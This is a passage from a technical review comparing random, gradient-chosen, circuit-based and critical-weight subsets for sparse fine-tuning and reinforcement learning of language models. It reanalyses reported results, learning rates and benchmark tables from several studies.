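The scores barely change as density falls, apart from a drop of about three points on RTE at the lowest density. Over the same range, the best learning rate rises by a factor of 5,000 on RTE and 50,000 on the other three tasks. On SST-2, the best rate rises tenfold with each of the first two tenfold cuts in density.

Such a high learning rate doesn't wreck the model because fewer weights move together, so each can take a longer step before their combined effect overshoots. In the six-weight model from earlier, a step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises every trainable weight by 1. With the mask that frees one weight in each half, this step meets both conditions. In full fine-tuning, the same step raises each sum by 3 when it needed to rise by 1. The next step overcorrects and leaves each sum 4 too low, and the errors keep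 growing.

Gradient descent is generally stable up to a learning rate inversely proportional to the steepest curvature of the loss. Xu and Zhang estimated this curvature in the OPT models and found that it fell as the masks got sparser. They also proved a version of the result for linear regression.

A high learning rate is also necessary because, as in the six-weight model, each weight has to move further when fewer are trained. Full fine-tuning of OPT-13B worked best on several tasks at a rate of 0.000001, which over 625 steps moves no weight by much more than 0.0006. Changes that small can alter the model's behaviour when billions of weights are trained, but not when only 130,000 are. Xu and Zhang found that the straight-line distance between the starting and final weights grew as the masks got sparser, even though fewer weights were moving. When they kept the rate low and trained for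 longer, scores kept improving. Low rates therefore fail because training ends too early, not because the solutions they lead to generalize badly.

A sparse mask has the drawback of needing its own learning rate search. For Llama 2, Xu and Zhang had to use a finer grid than for OPT, with three learning rates in every factor of ten.

### Random masks and LoRA with equal numbers of weights

Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) compared random masks with LoRA at about the same number of trainable weights in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma (2 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). Their masks covered every layer except the embeddings, which stayed frozen, and the classification head, a small output layer that they always trained in full. LoRA adapted only the query and value matrices, so the two methods also differed in which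 parts of the model they changed.

On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, masks at a density of about 0.05% came within 0.3 points of LoRA in all four models. However, training only the head already gave most of this accuracy. For base Gemma, the head alone reached 93.6%, the mask 96.3% and full fine-tuning 96.9%, so training the masked weights added 2.7 of the 3.3 points between the head alone and full fine-tuning.

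The results on seven GLUE tasks were more mixed. The table shows the averages of the reported scores. The "sparsest mask" trained 0.037% of Gemma's weights (about 800,000) and 0.048% of Mistral's (about 3.5 million). LoRA trained 925,000 parameters for Gemma and 3.5 million for Mistral.

| Method | Gemma, base | Gemma, instruction-tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
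| Full fine-tuning | 84.4 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Random mask, 5% | 85.6 | 83.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Random mask, 0.5% | 83.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Sparsest mask | 74.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| LoRA | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Head only | 66.2 | 56.2 | 75.3 | 84.2 |

In Mistral, the sparsest mask stays within about 0.7 points of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned Gemma is a less reliable test because its reference scores are oddly low. With full fine-tuning, it reached only 81.2% on QNLI, a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, while the base version reached 92.6%.

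The sparsest mask is 8.5 points behind LoRA in base Gemma. A low learning rate may be part of the reason. Rios and colleagues tried rates up to 0.001 on GLUE, whereas Xu and Zhang mostly got the best results with 0.001 at a density of 0.05% and 0.01 at a density of 0.01%. The pattern across tasks also suggests too little training. The mask fell furthest behind on CoLA, MRPC and RTE, which have the smallest training sets (2,182 to 7,551 examples) and so got the fewest steps in two epochs. It did no better than training the head alone on MRPC and RTE, but matched LoRA on SST-2, which has 66,349 examples.

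This explanation is not certain. On IMDB, a learning rate of only 0.00006 was enough at a similar density. On MNLI, which had 100,000 training examples, the mask still trailed LoRA by 7.5 points. It matched LoRA with about 10 million trainable weights instead of 800,000, so training too few weights may also have contributed to the gap.

Rios and colleagues tested only classification tasks because free text is harder to score. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) provides some evidence for other kinds of task, citing earlier work in which a random mask outperformed LoRA on mathematical reasoning.

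If random masks can match LoRA, LoRA's low-rank form may not be why it works. Rios and colleagues compared Gemma and Mistral with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the change in every feed-forward matrix had full rank, meaning that no product of two thinner matrices reproduces it exactly. They argue that the number of independent trainable parameters matters more than how an adapter arranges them. However, their finding does not rule out a good low-rank approximation, because a little noise is enough to give full rank to a change that is otherwise low-rank.

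Skills trained separately with random masks can also be combined. Rios and colleagues trained Gemma on SST-2 and, separately, on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, using a 1% mask each time. They then added both sets of changes to one copy of the model, keeping a separate head for each task. The merged model scored 96.7% on SST-2 and 84.4% on CoLA, slightly better than the two separate models, which scored 96.3% and 82.7%. Two independently drawn 1% masks share only about 1% of their trainable weights, so the two sets of changes rarely affect the same weight.

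For engineers, the main benefit of random masks is that they save memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. With a mask, each trained weight needs two more numbers to record its position in its matrix, but each frozen weight needs only its value. Rios and colleagues estimate that training 1% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model cuts memory from 56 gigabytes to 14.8. Training was also faster than full fine-tuning, but only when less than about 10% of the weights were trained.

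### Larger training sets

With only 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning has little chance to benefit from training more weights. Xu and Zhang therefore repeated two of their tasks with the full training sets. The clearest change was for OPT-1.3B on MultiRC, a task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.

| Method | 1,000 examples | About 27,300 examples |
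|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67.6 | 81.2 |
| LoRA | 69.9 | 78.3 |
| Random mask, 0.1% | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Random mask, 0.001% | 59.0 | 72.2 |

The 0.01% mask was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning on the small training set but almost seven points behind on the large one. The 0.1% mask lost much less and beat LoRA, even though LoRA trained slightly more weights.

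A large dataset does not always produce such a gap. On SST-2, with about 67,300 examples, OPT-1.3B scored 95.1 with full fine-tuning and 94.8 with a 0.001% mask. It had already scored 93.7 with full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so the remaining 66,000 or so added only 1.4 points, whereas on MultiRC the examples beyond the first 1,000 added 13.6.

Xu and Zhang attribute the gap to larger datasets needing more parameters to fit. They expect random masks to struggle on complex tasks and think masking leaves too little capacity for pretraining. They present the method as a way to show how much a pretrained model can express, and do not claim it is the best way to fine-tune one.

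### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

The contrast between SST-2 and MultiRC suggests that the number of weights needed depends on how much the model has left to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to unlock an existing ability.

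Their measure, excess description length (EDL), compares the model's loss during its first pass through n training examples with its loss after training:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for an even guess between two labels and 0 for a confident correct prediction.

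Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses on the first five, then learns the rule and makes no more mistakes, has an EDL of 5 bits. A model that needs 500 examples to learn the rule has an EDL of 500 bits. If the labels are random, encoding them with the model's predictions takes about 1,000 bits during training, and encoding the labels of 1,000 new questions would take the same, so the EDL is about zero, however well the model memorizes the training set.

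Elicitation can require little data and few trained weights because it only has to select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues give the example "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. One training example may be enough to show which kind of response is wanted. Picking one of a million existing behaviours takes 20 bits, and ten 16-bit weights can store 160.

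*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across model families, sizes and types of task, including for models trained to reason at length.

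Recovering 95% of the gap is a stricter test than reaching 90% of the full score. It took a number of parameters comparable to the roughly 23,000 that *Uni-LoRA* used to match full fine-tuning.

The figure for 10 to 100 parameters needs more caution, because "up to 50%" describes the best cases. The first half of the gap may also be easier to close, since the second half took roughly a hundred times as many parameters. One possible reason is that a pretrained model can fail a test by giving its answers in the wrong format, and Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns an answer format quickly and from little information. They recommend scoring only the answer, so that learning the format is not mistaken for learning the task.

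*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to trained language models and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. It also estimates how much predictive information a given number of trainable parameters can absorb, and uses these estimates to predict when methods such as LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning.

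Limits of this kind might explain the gap on MultiRC, but a lack of storage space alone can't. Each MultiRC label is a yes or a no, so the training set contains at most about 27,300 bits of labels. A 0.01% mask on OPT-1.3B trains about 130,000 weights, which could store about 2 million bits at 16 bits each, and even the 0.001% mask could store about 200,000 bits. The sparse masks' shortfall must therefore come either from how much the selected weights can influence the model's answers or from how well training can find the right values for them.

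## Do weights chosen for their importance beat random ones in supervised fine-tuning?

If a task depended on a few particular weights, training those weights should work much better than training the same number of random ones. In several comparisons using supervised fine-tuning, the chosen weights have only a small advantage. In others, random sets score many points lower, and in one they score far higher. The experiments with the largest gaps did not tune the learning rate separately for each set, so it is hard to tell whether a set did worse because it contained the wrong weights or because training changed them by the wrong amount.

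### Scoring a weight

Most methods that choose weights by importance start from the mean gradient S, the Fisher score F or the magnitude |θ| of a weight's pretrained value. S is the size of the average slope g over some examples of the task, and F is the average of g².

Magnitude can be computed from the model alone, without examples of the task. The full Fisher information has an entry for every pair of weights, and F, its diagonal version, keeps only the entries that pair a weight with itself. F equals S² plus the variance of g, so it can be high either because the slopes agree or because they differ widely.

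Researchers do not even agree on which end of the magnitude scale to train. PaFi, a method that Agarwal, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Step-by-Step Unmasking for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use as a baseline, trains the smallest weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, rank weights from the largest down. Four made-up weights show how much the rule matters:

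| Weight | Value | Slopes on four examples | Mean gradient | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 0.80 | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.01 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With a budget of one weight, the mean gradient selects A, Fisher selects B, largest magnitude selects C and smallest magnitude selects D.

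Agarwal and colleagues combine gradient and magnitude in one formula:

H = | g | / (| θ | + ε)ᵖ.

H depends only on the gradient when p is 0, and the smallest weights score highest when p is very large. The GLUE experiments use ε = 1 and p = 2, so the gradient of a weight of 0.05 is divided by only 1.05², or about 1.10. H is therefore close to a pure gradient score for all but unusually large weights. This may be why other values of ε and p made no statistically significant difference to the results.

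Gradient scores are quick to compute and repeatable. Sehanobish and Lovering scored all the entries of B in a LoRA adapter with 50 examples in under ten seconds. Scoring with 10 examples found more than 90% of the top 10,000 entries found with 100 examples, whereas two random sets of 10,000 entries would share less than 0.1%. However, the ranking depends on the frozen random matrix A. When they added noise as large as A itself, only 42% to 54% of the selected entries stayed the same.

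### Near ties after instruction tuning

Sehanobish and Lovering fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers, and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. They trained 50,000 entries of B in the smaller models and 100,000 in the two largest. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | Before training | Random | Mean gradient | Fisher | Full LoRA |
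|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.3 | 62.9 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 69.9 |

The chosen sets lead the random ones by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The standard errors of these averages are at most 0.2, so a small advantage is probably real.

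However, full LoRA improved four of the five models by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. The random sets achieved 18% to 38% of that gain and the better of the two chosen sets 55% to 100%, a much larger difference than the near-identical scores suggest. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 9.4 points from LoRA. Its random set achieved 91% of the gain and its chosen sets 95% and 97%, so choosing the weights helped least, relative to the gain, in the model that LoRA improved most.

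Other results from the same experiments make the size of the gap uncertain. For the 8-billion-weight Llama with 100,000 trained entries, Sehanobish and Lovering report a score for random entries of 69.1 in their main comparison and 69.6 in their discussion of budgets. That difference is about as large as the advantage they were measuring. They also report that random sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55% to 56% across a range of budgets, because accuracy collapsed on one of the seven benchmarks. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the 61.6% in the table.

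Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the near ties to consistent gradients. In SFT on mathematics problems, gradients from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign from step to step, the weight keeps moving in the right direction even when the gradient is small. Under GRPO, the gradients lacked this consistency, and random sets of weights failed.

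Sehanobish and Lovering fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts pictures as well as text, on visual mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MathVista benchmark was 62.5% before training and 66.9% with full LoRA. With 10,000 trained entries, accuracy was 66.4% when the entries were chosen at random, 67.8% when chosen by mean gradient and 66.8% when chosen by Fisher.

The vision encoder, which processes the picture, held 99% of the Fisher set's entries and 73% of the mean-gradient set's, but only 16% of the random set's. The other 84% of the random set was in the language part. Sehanobish and Lovering infer that the vision encoder is the bottleneck for this task. But the random set achieved 89% of LoRA's gain with most of its entries elsewhere. Perhaps its 1,600 or so entries in the vision encoder produced all of that gain. If not, the task can be learned in either part.

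### On GPQA Diamond, the choice of score mattered more

Sehanobish and Lovering describe one exception to the near ties. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested it on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The model scored 31.6% before training.

| Adapter and number of trained entries | Random | Mean gradient | Fisher | Full LoRA |
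|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main adapter, 5,000 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 50.7 |
| Main adapter, 50,000 | 36.5 | 40.6 | 35.4 | 50.7 |
| Rank-32 adapter, 5,000 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 36.6 |
| Rank-32 adapter, 50,000 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 36.6 |

In the first row, mean-gradient placement beat random placement by only 2.2 points, or about four questions. Random placement beat Fisher placement by ten points, although the paper reports a ten-point lead for informed placement over random.

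In that row, selecting weights by mean gradient and by Fisher gives results 12.2 points apart, a much larger gap than the one between mean gradient and random selection. Across the four rows, mean gradient beats random three times and Fisher loses to random three times. Anyone selecting weights for this task would first have had to choose the right score, and nothing in the Alpaca results suggested that Fisher would do badly.

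The scores are also erratic. Training ten times as many random entries in the main adapter lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 36.5%, even though extra trainable entries only make the adapter more flexible. Noise or poorly tuned training must explain some of these differences.

### Capturing more of the gradient

Chosen sets hold far more of the gradient than random ones, which makes the near ties surprising. The usual measure is the share of squared slopes that fall on the trained weights:

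ρ = (sum of gᵢ² over trained weights) / (sum of gᵢ² over all weights).

A random 0.05% of the entries captures 0.05% on average. Sehanobish and Lovering found that the top-scoring 0.05% captured 8% to 15%, or 160 to 300 times as much.

The share of the total squared gradient that falls on the trained weights determines how fast the loss starts to fall. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η times the sum of gᵢ² over the trained weights, where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. If this sum is 200 times as large for a chosen set as for a random one, the loss falls 200 times as fast at first at the same learning rate. Training the random set at a higher learning rate can make up some of the difference. AdamW shrinks the difference further, because it moves a weight with a small, steady gradient about as far per step as one with a large gradient.

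The initial gradient also doesn't determine where training ends. In the six-weight model from the first section, all slopes start at −2, so every pair of weights accounts for a third of the squared gradient. Training one weight from each half solves the task, but training only weights 1 and 2 can't bring the loss below 1. Weights with very different gradients can also reach the same result. If the first condition multiplied weight 1 by ten, its slope would be ten times as steep as weight 2's and its squared slope 100 times as large, but training either weight alone could still meet the condition.

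Sehanobish and Lovering also measured how much the entries of B had changed by the end of training. In SFT, the total squared change in the 10,000 top-scoring entries was only 0.24 to 0.46 times that in 10,000 random ones. So the entries with the steepest slopes at the start were not the ones SFT changed most.

### Choosing whole matrices with interpretability

Another way to choose what to train comes from interpretability research, which looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers find a circuit by replacing the signal on a connection with the signal from another input and measuring how much the output changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits are a good guide to what to train in *Navigating by Old Maps*.

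Each component was a whole matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head. In Mistral-7B, the researchers trained the 800 components of a task's circuit, about a fifth of the total, and froze the rest. As a control, they trained 800 randomly chosen components with the same ratio of attention to feed-forward matrices. The model had to learn one of five target tasks, such as arithmetic or Boolean logic, while keeping its ability to answer the science questions in OpenBookQA.

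Training either the circuit or the random components gave better accuracy than training every weight, and the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters helped because it makes two tasks easier to balance.

They attribute the circuit's failure to when it was found. Fine-tuning every weight changed the circuit, particularly in the attention layers, so training only a circuit found beforehand may freeze components that the fine-tuned model would have come to rely on. To test this, they found the circuit after ordinary fine-tuning, returned to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the target task and OpenBookQA. The choice of weights can therefore matter, but this method requires a completed training run first. Like the directions that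 Zhang and colleagues extracted from saved copies of a model, it uses knowledge of the solution.

Chen and colleagues also varied circuit size from 500 to 4,000 components. They report that circuits overtook random sets at about 3,000 to 3,500 components, or nearly 80% of the total. The lead was small, as arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for both kinds of set at every size. A random set that large also includes about 80% of any circuit. Chen and colleagues doubt that tuning so many components still counts as localization, because it is so close to full fine-tuning.

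Circuits did slightly better than random components at removing knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as one minus accuracy and found 0.736 for the circuit, 0.716 for random components and 0.685 for full fine-tuning. The circuit also kept more accuracy on OpenBookQA than the random set, 0.457 against 0.441. The two were almost equal, at 0.955 and 0.952, at removing the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Chen and colleagues argue that factual knowledge depends more on feed-forward matrices, whose role changes less during training, though a two-point lead on one dataset is only modest support for this.

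### A random baseline far behind on GLUE

Agarwal and colleagues report the clearest advantage for chosen weights. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a model with 184 million weights, on eight GLUE tasks and on recognizing names in news text. Their method, ID3, starts with no trainable weights. At each step it adds the few weights with the highest current H, until it reaches the budget. The other methods choose all their trainable weights before training. One of them trains only the model's biases, about 103,000 constants that the layers add to their outputs.

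| Trained weights | GLUE, 103,000 | GLUE, 320,000 | Names, 103,000 | Names, 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 83.8 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Highest Fisher score | 87.0 | 88.4 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Smallest magnitude | 86.7 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Biases only | 86.6 | – | 93.9 | – |
| ID3 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

With the smaller budget, the random set scored 8.4 points below the Fisher set on GLUE and 25 points below it on names. Full fine-tuning scored 88.6 on GLUE and 96.6 on names.

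Most of this advantage cannot come from finding the weights that matter for a particular task. Selecting the smallest weights or the biases requires no task data, so the selection is the same for every task, yet both came within half a point of Fisher on GLUE. Some property of these sets that isn't specific to the task makes them easier to train than a random set.

The learning rate may explain much of this difference. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method once at each of four rates, from 0.0001 to 0.0007, and reported the average of the four scores instead of the best. This favours methods that work at all four rates. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, which used other models, random masks of similar density mostly did best at 0.001, above all four of those rates. The random scores also varied much more between runs. On names, with the smaller budget, their standard deviation was 31.1, compared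 with 0.4 for Fisher. Three runs near 87 and one near 20 would give roughly the reported average and spread. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the random mask would do at its best rate.

The results by task also suggest that the random weights had not moved far enough. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, the random set scored 57.2% with the smaller budget and the Fisher set scored 83.3%. On QQP, with 364,000 examples and many more training steps, the scores were 86.1% and 87.4%. Rios and colleagues' sparsest masks also did worst on small datasets, which fits this explanation. But it does not explain everything, because the random set trailed by about five points on MNLI, which is even larger than QQP.

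Training only chosen weights can also fall short of full fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues trained 0.1% of the 2.7 billion weights in the language model MobileLLaMA on mathematics problems. Across six test sets, the average score was 36.3% with weights chosen by ID3, 35.4% with the smallest weights, and 56.8% with full fine-tuning. They didn't test randomly chosen weights. Their learning rate was 0.0003, below the range of 0.0005 to 0.002 that worked best for Xu and Zhang on Llama 2 at the same density.

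On one task, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the weights that ID3 trained with those that changed in full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning substantially changed weights that ID3 had left out. They interpret this as showing that full fine-tuning fails to distinguish important weights from unimportant ones. But the only evidence that the other weights are unimportant is that ID3 did not select them. One would expect the same result if a model could learn the task by changing any of many different sets of weights.

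### Training the weights a model depends on most

Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite, with random weights performing far better. They started from Yu and colleagues' discovery of "super weights", single weights whose removal ruins a language model. Training these weights might seem an efficient way to change a model's behaviour, since the model depends so heavily on them.

OLMo-1B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The critical weights were mostly in the matrices that produce the output of each feed-forward block, so the random control weights were drawn from the same matrices, excluding the critical positions.

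| What they trained | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Most critical weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Most critical weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Critical weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the same matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the critical weights destroyed an ability the model already had, while training the same number of random weights slightly improved that ability. OLMo-7B's score also fell from 73.3% to about 26% after training its critical weights, though that experiment had no random control.

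Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight can be important without being trainable on its own. Their explanation is that a critical weight works together with the rest of its row and column, which stay frozen. They also argue that any small set of coordinates covers few of the useful directions, but this applies equally to random sets, so it cannot explain the collapse.

A simpler possible explanation is that every run used a learning rate of 0.0001, and a critical weight probably needs a far smaller one. A weight's effect on the output is its value multiplied by the signal that reaches it. Subramanian and colleagues cite evidence that the signals at critical weights are about 1,000 times the typical size. Changing a critical weight by 0.01 would then alter the output as much as changing an ordinary weight by 10. AdamW changes both kinds of weight by about the same amount at each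 step, so a learning rate that suits random weights could be about 1,000 times too high for critical ones.

Some of the measurements fit this explanation. Training changed the critical weights by 8% on average and by up to 31%. In the largest run with neighbouring weights, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, a typical sign of steps that are too long. But when only the critical weights were trainable, the training loss fell while predictions on new text became much worse. Subramanian and colleagues interpret this as memorization. Repeating the experiment at much lower learning rates would show whether these weights are untrainable or only very sensitive.

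It is also unclear which weights they trained. They write in one passage that they ranked weights by magnitude, and in another that they used the positions identified by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the 4,096 must be other weights, presumably just large ones. If the set included those two, they alone might have caused the collapse. Training only the others would be a simple test of this.

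The random result also needs more runs, because its 3.5-point lead over the untrained model comes from a single run on one model. It also doesn't show that random weights are worse than LoRA. LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in the main comparison, above the random set's 64.18%, but averaged 62.90% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45. On OLMo-7B, the same method scored 77.3% in the main comparison but averaged 66.05% over ten runs, below the untrained model. Differences this large suggest that more than the random seed changed between the experiments.

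They also tested whether LoRA needs to change the positions it changes most. After training an adapter on OLMo-1B, they found the 1,000 positions with the largest changes, then trained again with the corresponding rows of B and columns of A frozen. Accuracy averaged 62.77% over three runs, compared with 62.72% for ordinary LoRA, so training could do equally well without changing those positions.

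### Deleting weights instead of adjusting them

A random set of weights can work in fine-tuning because training adjusts the values of whichever weights are trainable. If weights can only be set to zero, the result depends entirely on which ones are zeroed.

In the six-weight model, the last three weights are −1, 1 and 2, and they need to add up to 3 instead of 2. Training any one of them can achieve this, but the only deletion that works is removing the −1. The first three weights, 1, 0 and 2, need to add up to 4, which no deletion can achieve. A method that learns which weights to delete therefore has to find particular weights, and sometimes no choice of weights works.

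The effect of deleting a weight from a language model varies greatly from weight to weight. When Subramanian and colleagues set the two super weights of OLMo-1B to zero, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.6% to 27.0%. In Mistral-7B, deleting a single weight lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 25.6%. In five other models, they deleted two of the largest weights instead, and accuracy changed by less than half a point.

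They did not delete random weights from the same models as a control. Zhang and colleagues ran that control in the BERT experiment described earlier, and the random deletions were almost harmless.

As with BERT's outliers, a weight can be essential to a model without holding any particular skill. Deleting OLMo-1B's two super weights also raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on encyclopedia text from 13 to about 48,000. The model had lost its general command of language, along with its ability to answer science questions.

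## Do random subsets still work under reinforcement learning?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning effectively changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, and conjectured that training this subnetwork alone would reproduce the result of full training. But finding the subnetwork takes a complete training run. If a random subset chosen beforehand worked equally well, that run would be unnecessary, and the subnetwork would seem much less special.

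Adewuyi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that random masks work, but Sehanobish and Lovering reported in May that random adapter entries fail in base models. Both results may be correct, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

### Twenty random masks

Adewuyi and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight base model on competition problems from MATH and tested it on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. They trained the 0.5-billion-weight base model on GSM8K and its instruction-tuned version on Alphabet Sort, a two-turn task of putting names in order.

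At a density of 1%, the researchers trained each model through 20 different masks for 100 updates, or 150 on Alphabet Sort. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training, though in one passage the count is given as 20 out of 20. The training seed was fixed, so the runs differed only in their masks. If all 20 did succeed, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such masks would.

They also point out that the successful masks hardly overlap. Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two independent masks of density p share a fraction p² of the model and together cover 2p − p², so the expected similarity is

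p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p) = 0.01 / 1.99 ≈ 0.005.

The finding is that the masks succeed. Their measured overlap was 0.00503, but this low value follows from the sampling and would have been the same if every mask had failed.

The overlap does help to rule out one explanation, that a few weights common to all the masks do the work. Two 1% masks of the larger model share about 150,000 weights, or 0.01% of the model. Masks of that size did badly when Adewuyi and colleagues varied the density, using five masks at each level:

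| Density | Weights trained, 0.5B model | Learning rate | Weights trained, 1.5B model | Learning rate | Compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.0001 | 15 million | 0.0001 | About equal |
| 0.5% | 2.4 million | 0.0001 | 7.7 million | 0.0001 | About equal |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 0.001 | 1.5 million | 0.001 | About equal |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 0.001 | 770,000 | 0.001 | About equal |
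| 0.01% | 49,000 | 0.001 | 150,000 | 0.004 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 0.005 | 15,000 | 0.01 | Much worse |

Sparse masks also need much higher learning rates than full training under reinforcement learning, as Xu and Zhang found in supervised fine-tuning. Full training used a rate of 0.000001.

Adewuyi and colleagues stress that the drop comes at the same density in both models, but it could equally come at the same number of weights. The smaller model needed between 49,000 and 247,000 weights, and the larger one between 150,000 and 770,000, so a fixed requirement of about 200,000 would fit both.

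The drop may also come partly from unstable training. Masked runs collapsed more often than full ones, and Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the wide spread of scores at low densities to these collapses. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so one bad update can spoil the next batch. Some of the sparsest masks may therefore allow a good solution that training failed to reach.

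These results also don't show that the weights outside Mukherjee and colleagues' subnetwork can learn the task. If full training would change 5% to 30% of the weights, a random mask will include about the same share of them by chance. For a 1% mask of the larger model, that is 750,000 to 4.5 million weights, and even the low figure is about the size of the 0.05% masks that worked. A stricter test would draw masks only from weights that full training doesn't change.

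### Random entries in an adapter

Sehanobish and Lovering again trained selected entries of the adapter's matrix B. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and each run lasted 2,000 updates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | Trained entries | Untrained | Full LoRA | Random | Mean gradient | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10,000 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
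| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 79.3 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50,000 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50,000 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10,000 | 17.4 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 50,000 | 50.6 | 62.6 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
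| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 53.6 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50,000 | 43.6 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50,000 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.8 |

In the base models, random entries achieved at most 8% of full LoRA's gain, while chosen entries matched or came close to it. Even 1,000 well-chosen entries could be enough. With that many, Fisher selection brought Qwen2.5-3B to 62.4% on MATH-500, compared with 51.2% for random selection.

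The jump from 9.5% to 64.2% probably overstates how much the model improved. An appendix gives the same untrained model a score of 44.5%, so the low starting score may partly reflect answers that the grading program could not find. The prompt told the model to put its answer after a particular marker, and a base model may solve a problem without doing so. Random entries also failed in the larger base models, which started with much higher scores, so their failure doesn't depend on this one case.

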